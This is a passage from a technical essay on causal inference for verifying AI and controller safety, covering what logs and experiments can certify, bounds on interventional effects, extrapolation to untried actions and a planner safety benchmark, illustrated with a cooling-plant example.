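Most capable agents can't be assumed to carry a causal model that a verifier could use, partly because "capable" usually means something much weaker than the theorems require. For example, the plant's warning system should stay silent at every valve setting from −1 to 2, because the risk is always below one half. It would also stay silent if the valve had no effect. Without the mixtures that force the plant to overheat, the valve would have to go below −3 before the best choice changed.

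Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent's behaviour can be consistent with several world models. This limits how well anyone can predict what the agent will do in a new environment, even assuming that a world model guides its choices.

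The observer also has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose the warning system treats a missed overheating as twice as bad as a false alarm. It would then switch when the chance of overheating is one third. An observer who thought the two errors counted equally would infer a risk of 32% at V = 0 instead of 9.0%. In this simple case, the observer could discover the mistake by first testing the system on known mixtures of hot and cool hours. Discovering such a mistake would be much harder with an AI system whose training may have given it goals that its developers did not intend.

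Even a perfect agent may have no model of the harm that a safety specification is meant to prevent. If the plant discharges its coolant into a river, the owners may want to limit the river's temperature. But a controller scored only on plant temperature and coolant use doesn't need to model the river, so its choices would not reveal how the valve affects the river. Side effects are a common reason for writing a safety specification, and they are often outside the agent's task.

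This method also has a circularity problem. To confirm that an agent has low regret under a shift, a developer has to know how well its choices and the alternatives would turn out under that shift. Experiments that established this for every shift would usually reveal the causal model without the agent. The developer could test only a sample of shifts, but would then have to assume that the agent does equally well on the rest.

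The theorems may be more useful for rejecting claims of robustness. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data cannot identify the causal model, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under all the shifts. The plant's original logs don't record the load, so they are compatible with different effects of the valve. A company that trained a controller on those logs alone could not justify a promise that the controller would cope with any change.

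### Right predictions from wrong graphs

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents recover causal models in practice. Each trial uses a new structural causal model of three to seven properties of imaginary crystals, so the agent can't rely on remembered facts. The agent sees some earlier measurements, can experiment on one crystal, and must predict the resonance frequency of another crystal that obeys the same equations. An experiment shifts a property's baseline, but the property's causes still affect it, unlike in the surgery on the valve equation.

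The agent also writes its current causal graph and its equation for the frequency, which the researchers score separately from the prediction. The graph's F1 score combines the share of proposed arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that the agent proposed, and a perfect graph scores 1.

On six-variable systems with no experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-high predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of trials, but its graphs had an average F1 of 0.47. With a mixture of observations and its own experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80%, while the average F1 rose to 0.80.

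These results are consistent with the theorems. The agent can see all the other properties of the second crystal, and the equations have not changed, so it needs only the equation for the frequency. It can get the arrows among the other properties wrong without affecting its prediction.

However, a verifier may need those arrows. Suppose an agent has the right equation for the plant's temperature, but in its model the valve affects the load, when in fact the load affects the valve. The model can fit the logs perfectly, but it implies that holding the valve at 0 makes extreme loads less common, so it gives an overheating risk of 4.2% instead of 9.0%. The verifier in the first section approved the unsafe controller because of the same mistake.

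Agents can also find the right causal graph but get the numbers wrong. In four-variable systems, the accuracy of a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, fell from 48% to 24% when quadratic equations replaced linear ones, although it recovered the graph about as well as before. Giving it a well-chosen series of experiments, instead of letting it choose its own, raised its accuracy from 48% to 90% but made its graphs worse.

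Many agents also stopped too early, leaving about half of their permitted experiments unused. According to the project's summary, *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, the final hypothesis in failed trials matched only 45.6% of the data the agent had collected, compared with 90.8% in successful trials. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its hypothesis against its data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%.

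GPT-5.2-high was the strongest model tested, and its accuracy fell to 64% with seven variables. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now. But higher accuracy on the same task would not show that an agent's graph was right, because an agent can solve the task without the full graph. A causal model obtained from an agent is therefore best treated as a candidate to test against data, which may refute it but often cannot confirm it.

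## What data can certify and what they can only refute

A digital twin is a world model, a simulator that engineers or medical researchers build to predict how a machine or a patient will respond to interventions. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2026), Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues ask how far records of the real process can show that a twin is right.

Their definition of "right" is also the one a verifier needs. The real process starts from an observation x₀ and runs for T steps, and at each step someone acts and then observes the result. The twin takes a starting observation and a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T and produces a simulated run, partly at random. It is interventionally correct if, for every sequence of actions and practically every starting observation,

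distribution of simulated runs from x₀ under a₁, …, a_T = distribution of real runs from x₀ if someone carried out a₁, …, a_T.

A correct model of the cooling plant would give a 9.0% chance of overheating at V = 0, but it wouldn't have to predict which hours overheat. If a model is correct for every fixed sequence of actions, it is also correct for policies that choose each action based on earlier observations, as most controllers do. The hardest part of the definition to satisfy is "every sequence of actions", which includes sequences nobody has tried.

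### Why logs cannot certify a model

Cornish and colleagues prove that unless people followed a sequence of actions in every logged run, the logs do not determine what that sequence would cause, however many runs they contain. The proof constructs a second world with identical logs. In runs where people followed the sequence, the outcome stays the same. In the other runs, nobody saw what the sequence would have done, so we can assign any outcome. Assigning a false outcome changes the effect of the sequence without changing the logs.

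A verifier cannot certify a model from logs alone. No pattern in the logs appears only if the model is correct, because the second world has the same logs and needs a different model. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, but Cornish and colleagues think it is less well known among people who work on digital twins.

Accepting a twin because its output is close to the logs can mean accepting the wrong model. Cornish and colleagues give an example about cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. The drivers know how old their pads are and avoid braking hard on old ones, but the logs don't record the age of the pads. A twin that describes only cars with new pads will therefore match the logs better than one that is right about the whole fleet, just as the model with a 4.2% risk matched the plant's logs better.

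Certification is possible if we assume no hidden confounding. Taufiq (2024) explains in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* that, in medicine, this means the data contain all the information clinicians use to choose treatments. The assumption holds in randomised trials, and also where the recorded history and the actions fully determine what happens next, as they may in some low-level physics. Cornish and colleagues consider it rarely true for most other data. Recording more variables seldom settles the matter, because logs that include the age of the brake pads may still omit other confounders, such as the weather.

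### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows that most systems have a double like the second world in the proof, contrived as that world may look. The paper sorts questions about a system into three layers: observational, interventional and counterfactual. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently.

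The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one layer do not determine all the answers at the next layer. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, because for every structural causal model there is another model with the same observational distribution but different effects under intervention.

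In one example, each patient has two hidden coin flips. In the records, half the patients get a treatment, half recover, and the two are independent. Perhaps the first coin decides who gets treated, the second decides who recovers, and the treatment does nothing. But the same records could come from a world in which doctors treat only the patients whose coins match. There, patients recover if their first coin is heads, treated or not. The treatment would also save those who flip tails and then heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match. Treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 1/2 in the first world and raise it to 3/4 in the second.

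The theorem applies to data without assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. If we know the plant's causal graph and the logs record the load, backdoor adjustment gives the correct 9.0%.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the worst-case error that remains. Suppose two models fit the observations equally well but disagree about 40% of the interventions in some list. A learner that has only observations must choose one set of predictions, and where the models disagree, each prediction can match at most one of them. In the worst case, the learner will be wrong about at least 20% of the interventions, half of those in dispute. More observations of the same kind don't reduce this figure if they never include the situations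 in which the two models differ.

Experiments answer interventional questions, but they usually leave counterfactual ones open. Suppose a trial finds that half the patients recover with the treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may affect nobody, or it may save half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial shows only that the share of patients harmed is between zero and one half. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that statistics cannot verify any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments, even if we know the order in time of all the variables.

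The wording of a safety specification therefore affects whether data can certify that a policy meets it. "At most 5% of patients die under this policy" is an interventional requirement, which a trial can check. "At most 5% of patients die under this policy but would have lived without it" is a counterfactual requirement, and even a trial with unlimited patients may not settle whether the policy meets it.

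### Refuting a model with bounds

Although logs can't show that a model is correct, they can show that it is wrong. Suppose people took action a in 70% of the logged runs, and harm followed in 2% of those. Under do(a), everyone takes the action. The runs in which people took it anyway contribute 0.70 × 0.02, or 1.4 percentage points of harm. We don't know what the action would have done in the other 30%. It might never have caused harm there, or it might always have done so, which adds between 0 and 30 points. So

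1.4% ≤ P(harm | do(a)) ≤ 31.4%.

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990, and they hold however strong the hidden confounding is. They refute models that predict 50% or 1% harm. A model that predicts 5% is consistent with them, but the true figure could be 30%. For the true figure to be that high, the action would have to have caused harm in about 95% of the runs in which people avoided it, had they taken it. This could happen because competent people avoid an action when they can see that it is dangerous.

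If people took the action in a share p of runs and harm followed in a share h of those, the probability of harm if the action were taken in every run lies between ph and ph + 1 − p. Cornish and colleagues prove that tightening such bounds requires further assumptions, because each end of the range is the true value in some possible world with the same logs.

The bounds can sometimes certify an action even though they can't certify a model. If the specification allowed harm in 35% of runs, action a would meet it regardless of confounding, as long as conditions stayed as they were in the logs. But certifying a 5% limit with h still at 2% would require logs in which people took the action in about 97% of runs. Without assumptions about confounding, logs can therefore certify a strict limit only for actions people already take nearly all the time.

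The bounds also cannot refute the faulty model in the first section. We count every valve opening within half a unit of 0 as V = 0. These openings account for 28% of the plant's logged hours, and the plant overheated in 4.2% of those hours. The bounds run from 1.2% to 73.5%, so they include both the faulty model's 4.2% and the true 9.0%.

No other test of the same logs would catch the error, because a plant whose valve did nothing could also have produced them. The bounds cannot refute any model that reproduces the logged frequencies, since h always lies between ph and ph + 1 − p. They are therefore most useful for testing models that come from sources other than the logs, such as physics simulators and expert judgement.

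The bounds are wider for sequences of actions. If people take the right action 70% of the time, independently at each of four steps, they complete the sequence in 24% of runs, and the bounds are 76 percentage points apart. Cornish and colleagues reduce this problem by asking about subgroups defined partly by what happens during the sequence.

Suppose the plant's operators open the valve wide in the first hour of 80% of runs, and the temperature then falls in half of those. They close the valve again in 90% of the runs where the temperature falls and in none of the others. The sequence "open, then close" therefore occurs in 36% of runs, so the bounds on its overall effect are 64 points apart. We could instead bound its effect only in the runs where opening the valve would make the temperature fall. The logs don't identify all of these, because in 20% of runs the operators never opened the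 valve. Cornish and colleagues' method keeps every run that could belong to the subgroup, judging by what happened before the operators departed from the sequence. That leaves 60% of all runs. The operators completed the sequence in 60% of the runs that remain (36 out of every 60), so the bounds are only 40 points apart.

### Testing a simulator on sepsis patients

Cornish and colleagues applied their method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared the simulator with intensive-care records of 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, over the first four hours of their stay. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, in 25 combinations.

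The researchers used 583 of the patients to choose which hypotheses to test and the other 11,094 to test them. Each hypothesis concerned one of 14 physiological quantities, such as heart rate, in one subgroup of patients under one sequence of treatments. It stated either that Pulse's average was not below the lower bound or that it was not above the upper bound. The researchers tested 1,442 hypotheses using 26,115 simulations. Calculating the bounds requires a lowest and a highest possible value for each quantity. Blood chemistry has no natural limits of this kind, so the researchers capped each quantity at its 20th and 80th percentiles. They also corrected for the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false rejection was at most 5%.

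The tests rejected hypotheses about 10 of the 14 quantities. Nine of these account for 85 rejections, including 24 of the 94 hypotheses about chloride in the blood and 21 of the 94 about sodium. Pulse's errors were in a consistent direction for each quantity. Its values were too low for chloride and skin temperature, for example, and too high for sodium and glucose. Manski's original bounds, which ignore what happens along the way, gave only 21 rejections for the same nine quantities, or about 5% of the hypotheses tested, compared with 10% for the new bounds.

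This is strong evidence against Pulse for these patients, because the method allows for any amount of hidden confounding. Developers can also use it to decide where to look for the fault. The hypotheses that survived are much less informative. For one treatment sequence, Pulse's average for bicarbonate was close to the logged average, but the bounds refuted it in the first hour. For another sequence, the gap was larger, but the bounds refuted nothing. An engineer who looked only at the gaps would have trusted Pulse where the bounds refuted it. Even the rejections apply only to conditions like those in the records, and Cornish and colleagues caution that the results may mislead if patients respond differently by the time someone uses the simulator.

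### What experiments add

If someone sets the action at random, bounds are no longer necessary for that action. With 1,500 independent hours at V = 1, the plant's owners would have about an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the risk of overheating at that setting is below 5%. They would need a causal model only for the valve settings and combinations that the trial left out.

Modularity links one experiment to another, because a mechanism that nobody replaced should work the same way in both. Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A New Characterization of the Experimental Implications of Causal Bayesian Networks*, worked out exactly what this implies when there are no hidden variables. They consider the distributions that result from fixing every possible set of variables at every possible value. Some causal network could have produced the whole collection if and only if it meets three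 conditions:

- **Effectiveness.** A variable that the experimenters set to a value has that value.
- **Markov.** If the experimenters hold everything fixed except two groups of variables, the groups vary independently. Each has the distribution it would have if the experimenters held the other group fixed too.
- **Recursiveness.** No chain of effects leads from a variable back to itself.

Once someone has fixed all the direct causes of a variable, intervening on other variables should not change it. This is easy to check in the plant. With the load fixed at 1 and the valve at 0, the temperature should average 2 whether or not anyone forces the alarm to read 0. If forcing the alarm changes that average, perhaps because the alarm controls a fan, the model is wrong.

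With hidden variables the Markov condition no longer holds, but a set of inequalities replaces it. Tian, Kang and Pearl (2006), in *A Characterization of Interventional Distributions in Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, derive them and show that they can bound the effect of a combination that nobody has tried. Write x for an open coolant valve, y for an open vent and z for a plant that stays cool, with subscripts for whatever the experimenters set. Then

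P_xy(z) ≥ P_y(x, z) + P_x(y, z) − P(x, y, z).

Suppose that when experimenters hold only the vent open, the valve is also open and the plant cool in 50% of hours. When they hold only the valve open, the vent is also open and the plant cool in 55%. In ordinary operation, both are open and the plant is cool in 35%. Holding both open must then keep the plant cool in at least 50 + 55 − 35 = 70% of hours. This 70% is the share of hours in which at least one of the two would have been open without being forced and the plant would have stayed cool with both open. We subtract the 35% because the 50% and the 55% both include those hours.

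Tian and colleagues conclude that if experimental results violate one of the inequalities, the system may contain a feedback loop or the experiments may have been faulty. The experimenters may have failed to randomise properly, or their interventions may have had side effects, like the draught from the door in Cartwright's example.

Results that satisfy all the inequalities are no evidence of modularity for interventions outside the experiments. For example, the operators might move the valve and the vent by hand, while the new controller uses two electric motors on one circuit. Running both motors trips the circuit, which stops the coolant pump. Each experiment uses only one motor, so the results look modular and the 70% bound seems to follow. A plant with this wiring fault and a plant without it produce identical data until the controller opens both the valve and the vent, and the faulty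 plant overheats. The 70% bound assumes that opening both changes nothing except the two mechanisms it replaces, which neither experiment tested.

Tests can certify predictions about untested interventions if we assume that the true model is on a list of candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues start with all the candidates that fit the observations. They carry out an intervention for which at least two candidates predict different results, then discard every candidate whose prediction was wrong. They repeat this until the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every permitted intervention up to a chosen size, which reflects how many variables the intervention moves from their observed values. If the true model was on the list, it is among the remaining candidates, so they all predict the results of these interventions correctly, including the untested ones.

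Researchers tested this on image classifiers that read three-digit numbers, with ink colour that varied with the size of the digit. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from those based on shape 26% of the time. An average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to certify what a network was responding to, and the certificates held whenever the right description was among the candidates.

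The method is unreliable when its list of candidates doesn't include a correct one. In another test, every candidate relied on an internal unit that the network bypassed, so all of them were wrong. The procedure sometimes issued a certificate anyway, with no sign of trouble. Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of these invalid certificates.

The plant could go wrong in the same way. In the section on invariant causal prediction, data from two environments could not settle whether a unit of coolant lowered the temperature by one unit or raised it by three. A short trial at V = 1 would rule out the second answer and certify the first for every valve setting. But if the cooling effect levels off above V = 1, neither answer is right, and the trial would not reveal this.

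### Looking for hidden confounding across environments

Many systems are too dangerous or expensive to experiment on, but their owners may have logs from many sites or shifts. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) uses such logs to look for hidden confounders. The method assumes that how people choose actions and how outcomes arise may both differ between sites or shifts, but vary independently of each other.

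Suppose the plant has no record of the load, and each shift of operators habitually opens the valve by its own extra amount c, so that V = c + L + N₂. An engineer fits a straight line for temperature against valve opening in each shift. The true temperature equation is the same in every shift, but the fitted line has slope 0 and intercept −c, so shifts that open the valve further seem to have a naturally cooler plant. The operators' habits shouldn't affect the equation for temperature, so this pattern points to a hidden confounder. If the engineer records the load and includes it in the regression, the intercept is 0 in every shift.

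Karlsson and Krijthe's algorithm does this with any number of recorded variables. In each environment, it fits one regression for the action and another for the outcome, then measures how strongly the two sets of coefficients vary together across environments. To estimate how much of this association could be due to chance, it resamples the data many times and shuffles one set of coefficients between environments.

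One test of the algorithm used records of twin births in the United States, with the state of birth as the environment and with simulated treatments and outcomes that had five confounders. When some confounders were missing from the data, the algorithm detected this more often than two earlier methods did. When all five were present, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

A rejection shows that at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one. Suppose some sites have older heat exchangers, and their operators have learned to open the valve further to compensate. The mechanisms that set the valve and the temperature then vary together across sites, so the test will reject even if no hidden variable affects both valve and temperature within any site. Regressions of the wrong form can also cause false rejections. When Karlsson and Krijthe fitted straight lines to a system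 with quadratic relationships, the false alarm rate rose above the intended 5%.

The test can also miss real confounding. It can detect confounding only if the way people choose actions or the distribution of the hidden variable changes between environments, and even that may not be enough. For example, if the plant's shifts differed only in how strongly they responded to the load, the average valve opening would be the same in all of them. The test would find nothing, although the data from every shift that responded to the load would give the wrong slope.

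### Which assumptions data can check

Data can refute a causal graph more easily than they can refute the absence of confounding. The plant's graph would be wrong if the logs showed that load and alarm were still correlated among hours with the same temperature. But a graph that agrees with the logs may still be wrong, because different graphs can produce the same data. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, X affects Z and Z affects Y in one model, and both arrows are reversed in the other. The two models produce the same data, but changing X affects Y only in the first. Tian and Pearl show that experiments on every set of variables leave just one possible graph if no variables are hidden.

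In the table, "testable" means that suitable data can support or refute an assumption, apart from sampling error. "Refutable only" means that data can show that an assumption is false but not that it is true. An assumption is "untestable" if the only way to check it is to take the action whose outcome it predicts.

| Assumption | Status | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounding | Refutable only | Logs from many environments, or a randomised trial to compare with the logs; randomising the action makes the assumption true by design |
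| Correct causal graph | Refutable only from logs; testable by experiment if no variable is hidden | Logs of every variable in the graph; to confirm it, experiments on all of them |
| Modularity under tested interventions | Testable | Trials of those interventions that also record the variables they should leave alone |
| Modularity under untested interventions | Untestable | None until someone tries the intervention |
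| Functional form outside the data | Untestable | None until someone collects data in that range |

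## Predicting actions that were never tried

Modularity means that a new action leaves every mechanism it doesn't replace unchanged. Even when this holds perfectly, a verifier needs to know the functional form of those mechanisms to predict how they will respond to their new inputs, because they may never have been observed with such inputs.

An action can be new in four ways, and a prediction needs a different assumption for each. Suppose the owners of the cooling plant have run randomised trials at every valve opening from −1 to 2. Their controller might then propose to:

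- open the valve to 4, which is a new value of a variable that people have set before;
- open the valve and the vent together, when people have only opened one at a time;
- hold down the load by turning work away, when nobody has ever controlled the load;
- spray the outside of the building with water, for which the model has no variable at all.

### Valve openings beyond the tested range

In the trials, each unit of opening lowered the temperature by one unit. If that continues beyond 2, the chance of overheating at V = 4 is 0.1%. If the cooling levels off at 2 because the pipe is full, the chance is 1.3%. And if the pump starts to draw in air beyond 2, so that each further unit of opening undoes one unit of cooling, the chance is 9.0%. All three possibilities fit the trials equally well.

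Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove that the problem is general. In their setup, the outcome is f(X) plus noise, where f is the causal effect of X, and hidden variables may affect both X and the outcome. They judge a predictor by its worst-case mean squared error over a set of interventions on X. Suppose we know only that f is continuous, and some interventions move X outside the support of the data. Then for any predictor and any number c, there is a model that produces the same data but in which the predictor's worst-case error exceeds the lowest worst-case error achievable in that model by at least c.

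One can build such a model by keeping f unchanged wherever there are data and bending it as sharply as necessary elsewhere. The argument holds however the predictor was obtained, so neither a better learning algorithm nor more data from the same range would help.

Once the data determine f inside the support, predictions also hold for new ways of using the same range, such as a controller that keeps the valve near 2 almost all the time. To predict outside the support, we have to restrict f to a family in which any two functions that agree on the support agree everywhere, such as straight lines or polynomials up to a fixed power. Christiansen and colleagues' method, NILE, lets f curve freely within the data but assumes that it continues in a straight line outside. If the chosen assumption holds, predictions are valid however far the new action is from the old ones, so they depend heavily on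 that assumption.

A limit on the slope of f is easier to defend but gives a weaker result. If two functions agree at the edge of the data and neither has a slope steeper than K, they can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from the edge. Christiansen and colleagues show that for actions that set X from outside, the excess in the worst squared error is then at most 4K²δ². In the plant, suppose engineers are sure that one unit of opening never changes the temperature by more than one unit in either direction. The risk at V = 4 then lies between 0.1% and 9.0%, so they can't tell whether it meets the 5% limit. But they can certify every opening up to 3.32, which is well beyond the tested range. If they also know that opening the valve never warms the plant, the risk at V = 4 is at most 1.3%, and they can certify that setting too.

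Often a system can only set a variable further upstream. Suppose the controller sets the voltage of the valve's motor, and engineers know that temperature is linear in valve opening but don't know how the motor behaves at high voltages. An untested voltage could then open the valve by any amount. Christiansen and colleagues prove a corresponding impossibility result and note that the same difficulty arises with categories. If the controller can switch to a brand of motor that nobody has used, data on the other brands don't determine how far the valve will open.

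### Using noise to see further

In one situation, we can extrapolate a curved relation without assuming its shape. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, consider an action a that affects an outcome Y through an intermediate variable Z:

Z = m·a + R, Y = ℓ(Z) + U

Here m is a number, R and U are noise, and ℓ can be almost any function. The action is independent of both noise terms, but R and U may depend on each other, so there can be hidden confounding between Z and Y. The average outcome of a new action a* is then

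E[Y | do(a*)] = E[ℓ(m·a* + R)].

To calculate this, an analyst first regresses Z on the action to find m, then subtracts m·a from Z to find R in each record. The analyst next learns ℓ from how the outcome varies with Z, adjusting for R in case R and U are related, and finally averages ℓ over the values of Z that the new action would produce.

The third step works because noise has already taken Z to those values, even though no tested action was aimed there. This requires unbounded noise. If R stayed within ±1, any action higher than the highest one tested would sometimes push Z beyond every value in the data. Bounded noise can still let us predict the effects of untested actions that fall between tested ones, but not of actions above the highest one tested.

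Suppose engineers have tried pump speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coolant flow is the speed plus a normally distributed pressure fluctuation with mean 0 and variance 1, where speed and flow are both measured from their usual levels. The strain on a pipe joint is the square of the flow. At speed s the average strain is s² + 1, so at speed 3 it is 10. A straight line fitted to strain against speed over the tested range predicts only 3.8. Saengkyongam and colleagues' method gives 10, because it learns the relation from flows, which varied much more than speeds did.

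It may need a very long record, though. The flow exceeds 5 in 2.3% of hours at speed 3, but only about once in 16 years in the tested range. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so an engineer with an ordinary logbook would have to guess how the strain behaves at the highest flows.

Saengkyongam and colleagues also treat the case where Z is hidden and the analyst sees only a complicated function of it, such as a camera image. They prove that if the action affects Z linearly, the analyst can recover Z up to a change of scale, direction and origin, and that this is sufficient for the prediction. The method worked in their simulations, where the assumptions were true.

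### Two known actions at once

Predicting the result of some new combinations of actions requires no assumption beyond modularity. Suppose the controller holds the valve at 1 while a technician recalibrates the alarm. The trials covered that valve opening, and the alarm isn't an input to the temperature equation. A structural causal model can therefore predict the joint result by combining mechanisms learned separately.

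Predicting the effect of opening both the valve and the vent is harder, because both are inputs to the same equation. Suppose the vent has its own motor, and the trials opened the valve only with the vent at 0 and the vent only with the valve at 0. The results fit T = 2L − V/2 − W/2 + N₃, where W is the vent opening. With both openings at 2, this equation gives an overheating risk of 1.3%. But the true equation might have an extra term, +VW/2, because an open vent lowers the pressure that drives the coolant. The trials could not have detected this term, because it is zero whenever either opening is 0. With both openings at 2, it adds two units of heat, and the risk is 9.0%. The fitted equation would then underestimate the risk even though no mechanism had changed.

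Predicting the effect of both together therefore requires either data with both open or an assumption about how their effects combine. The usual assumption is that the effects add up, which requires choosing a scale on which to add them. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) allows that scale to be hidden. In its model, each action shifts some hidden variables by fixed amounts, the shifts from different actions add up, and the measurements are a smooth, reversible function of the hidden variables.

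For example, suppose a gauge reads eᶻ, where z is a hidden variable, normally distributed with mean 0, and two actions each raise z by 1. Either action alone raises the median reading from 1 to about 2.7. Adding the two changes in the reading predicts a median of about 4.4 for both actions together. Adding the shifts in z instead gives e² ≈ 7.4, which is correct in this model.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the data determine the effect of a new action if that action is a weighted sum of the tested actions' differences from a reference condition. Data on three single actions are then enough to predict the effect of combining any two of them. They are also enough to predict the effect of doubling the dose of one action, because in the model each action shifts the hidden variables in proportion to its dose. The proof requires that the hidden variables are normally distributed, that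 their number is known, and that the tested actions shift them in enough different directions.

Trials of single actions cannot test whether the shifts add together, because any set of separate shifts would fit them. Even when the theorem applies, the method can predict measurements poorly. In one simulation with two hidden variables, it placed the new action correctly on the hidden scale, but its predicted measurements were partly wrong. The new hidden values lay mostly outside the region where it had learned to turn hidden values into measurements.

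### New targets and missing variables

Nobody has ever controlled the plant's load, but it has varied on its own. If the logs record the load, an engineer can look up the hours when it was at −1 and find that the plant overheated in 0.2% of them. The plant would overheat equally often if the controller held the load at −1 while the operators kept running the valve, because nothing in the plant affects both load and temperature.

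This prediction relies on the causal graph, including its assumption that the load and the temperature have no hidden common cause. If hot weather raised both, hours with a light load would also have cooler weather, and limiting the load would help less than the logs suggest. The plant's original logs had the same problem with the valve because they did not record the load.

Spraying the building with water is a different case, because the model has no equation for this action to replace. Someone first has to translate the action into the model's variables. An engineer might judge that spraying is equivalent to opening the valve by half a unit. The model would then return a probability, but it would be no more reliable than that judgement.

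Von Kügelgen and colleagues formalise such judgements for genes. Suppose researchers have switched off two genes. Switching off gene 1 raises one hidden variable by one unit, and switching off gene 2 raises another by one unit. Researchers can't predict the effect of switching off gene 3 from these experiments alone. But suppose the scientific literature lets them describe each gene with four numbers: (1, 1, 1, 1) for gene 1, (1, −1, −1, 1) for gene 2 and (1.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2) for gene 3. The third list is the first plus 0.2 times the second. If effects are linear in these descriptions, switching off gene 3 raises the first hidden variable by 1 unit and the second by 0.2.

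The prediction is definite, but it is wrong if gene 3 actually raises both by 1. More experiments on genes 1 and 2 would not reveal the error, because the error is in the description of gene 3. For a safety guarantee, it is usually better to prohibit actions that need this kind of translation until someone has tried them under supervision.

### A planner tested on pairs of actions

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested whether causal structure helps a system avoid harm when it considers new combinations, using five artificial systems with 10 variables and two with 20. At each step, every variable's value depended on the previous values of its causes, plus noise. The models learned from 10,000 steps, and at about half of these the experiment set one randomly chosen variable to a value between −1.5 and 1.5.

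A planner then used each learned model to choose among six candidate actions:

1. It simulated each action for three steps.
2. It discarded any action that the model predicted would push a designated safety variable over a threshold.
3. From the rest, it took the action with the best predicted value of a goal variable. If none was left, it did nothing.

The safety variable was the one with the most direct and indirect causes, so the model had to trace effects through the system. Each system had 300 test episodes, and in a quarter of them no candidate was safe. In one version of the test, each candidate set a single variable, as in training, and in the other, each set two at once, which never happened in training.

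The causal model, called AC-LSCM, has a small neural network for each variable, learns which variables feed into which, and treats actions as interventions. Madapathi compared it with three neural networks without this structure: a variational autoencoder, a recurrent network and a small Transformer.

An unstructured model might fail only because it handles actions badly, so as a control, Madapathi also ran each unstructured model with a wrapper that predicts the next state as if no action had been taken, then overwrites the variables that the action sets. As a second control, Madapathi gave either all the models or none of them extra data showing what would have happened under the same noise with a different action.

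The scores below are normalised excess violations. A planner that knows the true equations scores 0, and one that assumes actions have no effect scores 1.

| Model used by the planner | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, with the true graph supplied | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Causal, with a learned graph | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
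| Best unstructured model, with wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Best unstructured model, without wrapper | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal, with learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

On the unseen pairs in ten-variable systems, the causal model scored 0.18 and its best competitor scored 0.28, and the causal model was safer in 13 of 15 paired runs. For single variables, the difference was within the noise. We would expect this pattern from modularity, since composing separate mechanisms should matter most for untried combinations.

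The wrapper alone lowered the competitor's score on pairs from 0.40 to 0.28, which closed more than half of the original gap. A designer who knows which variables an action sets can therefore get much of the benefit without a causal model. The extra data on alternative actions lowered the causal model's score only in the 20-variable systems, where the score for single variables fell from 0.41 to 0.33. The extra data did not make the unstructured models reliably safer.

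The model in the last row of the table learns its own latent variables instead of using the observed ones, so an action may be applied to the wrong variable. An instruction to set the third observed variable to 1 sets the third latent variable to 1, and nothing in training makes the two correspond. The score on pairs was 0.73, much worse than for any model without causal structure. With the wrapper it improved to 0.28, the same as the best unstructured model.

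In the first version of the study, Madapathi claimed that the causal model produced 36 times fewer safety violations than a Transformer, but he withdrew that claim in the new version. One reason is that the original model had learned an empty causal graph in every run. It had missed all eight arrows in the true graph, and Madapathi had mistaken the resulting error count of 8 for a sign that the model had learned the graph precisely.

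The other reason was the test's design. Every candidate action set the safety or goal variable directly, so a model only had to predict that a variable takes the value it is set to. The unsafe values also lay between 1.6 and 2.5, outside the training range. When Madapathi moved them inside the range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The first version had measured how well a Transformer handles values outside its training range, but presented the result as evidence about causal reasoning.

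Even the corrected results come from favourable conditions. The artificial systems have the same form as the causal model, every variable is visible, and the target of each action is known. The causal planner still violated the safety condition in 8% to 21% of episodes with single-variable actions, depending on the system, compared with 4% to 16% for the planner that knew the true equations. Because the learned graphs were nearly perfect, most of the remaining error came from imprecise mechanisms and noisy observations.

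### Predicting the effects of genes

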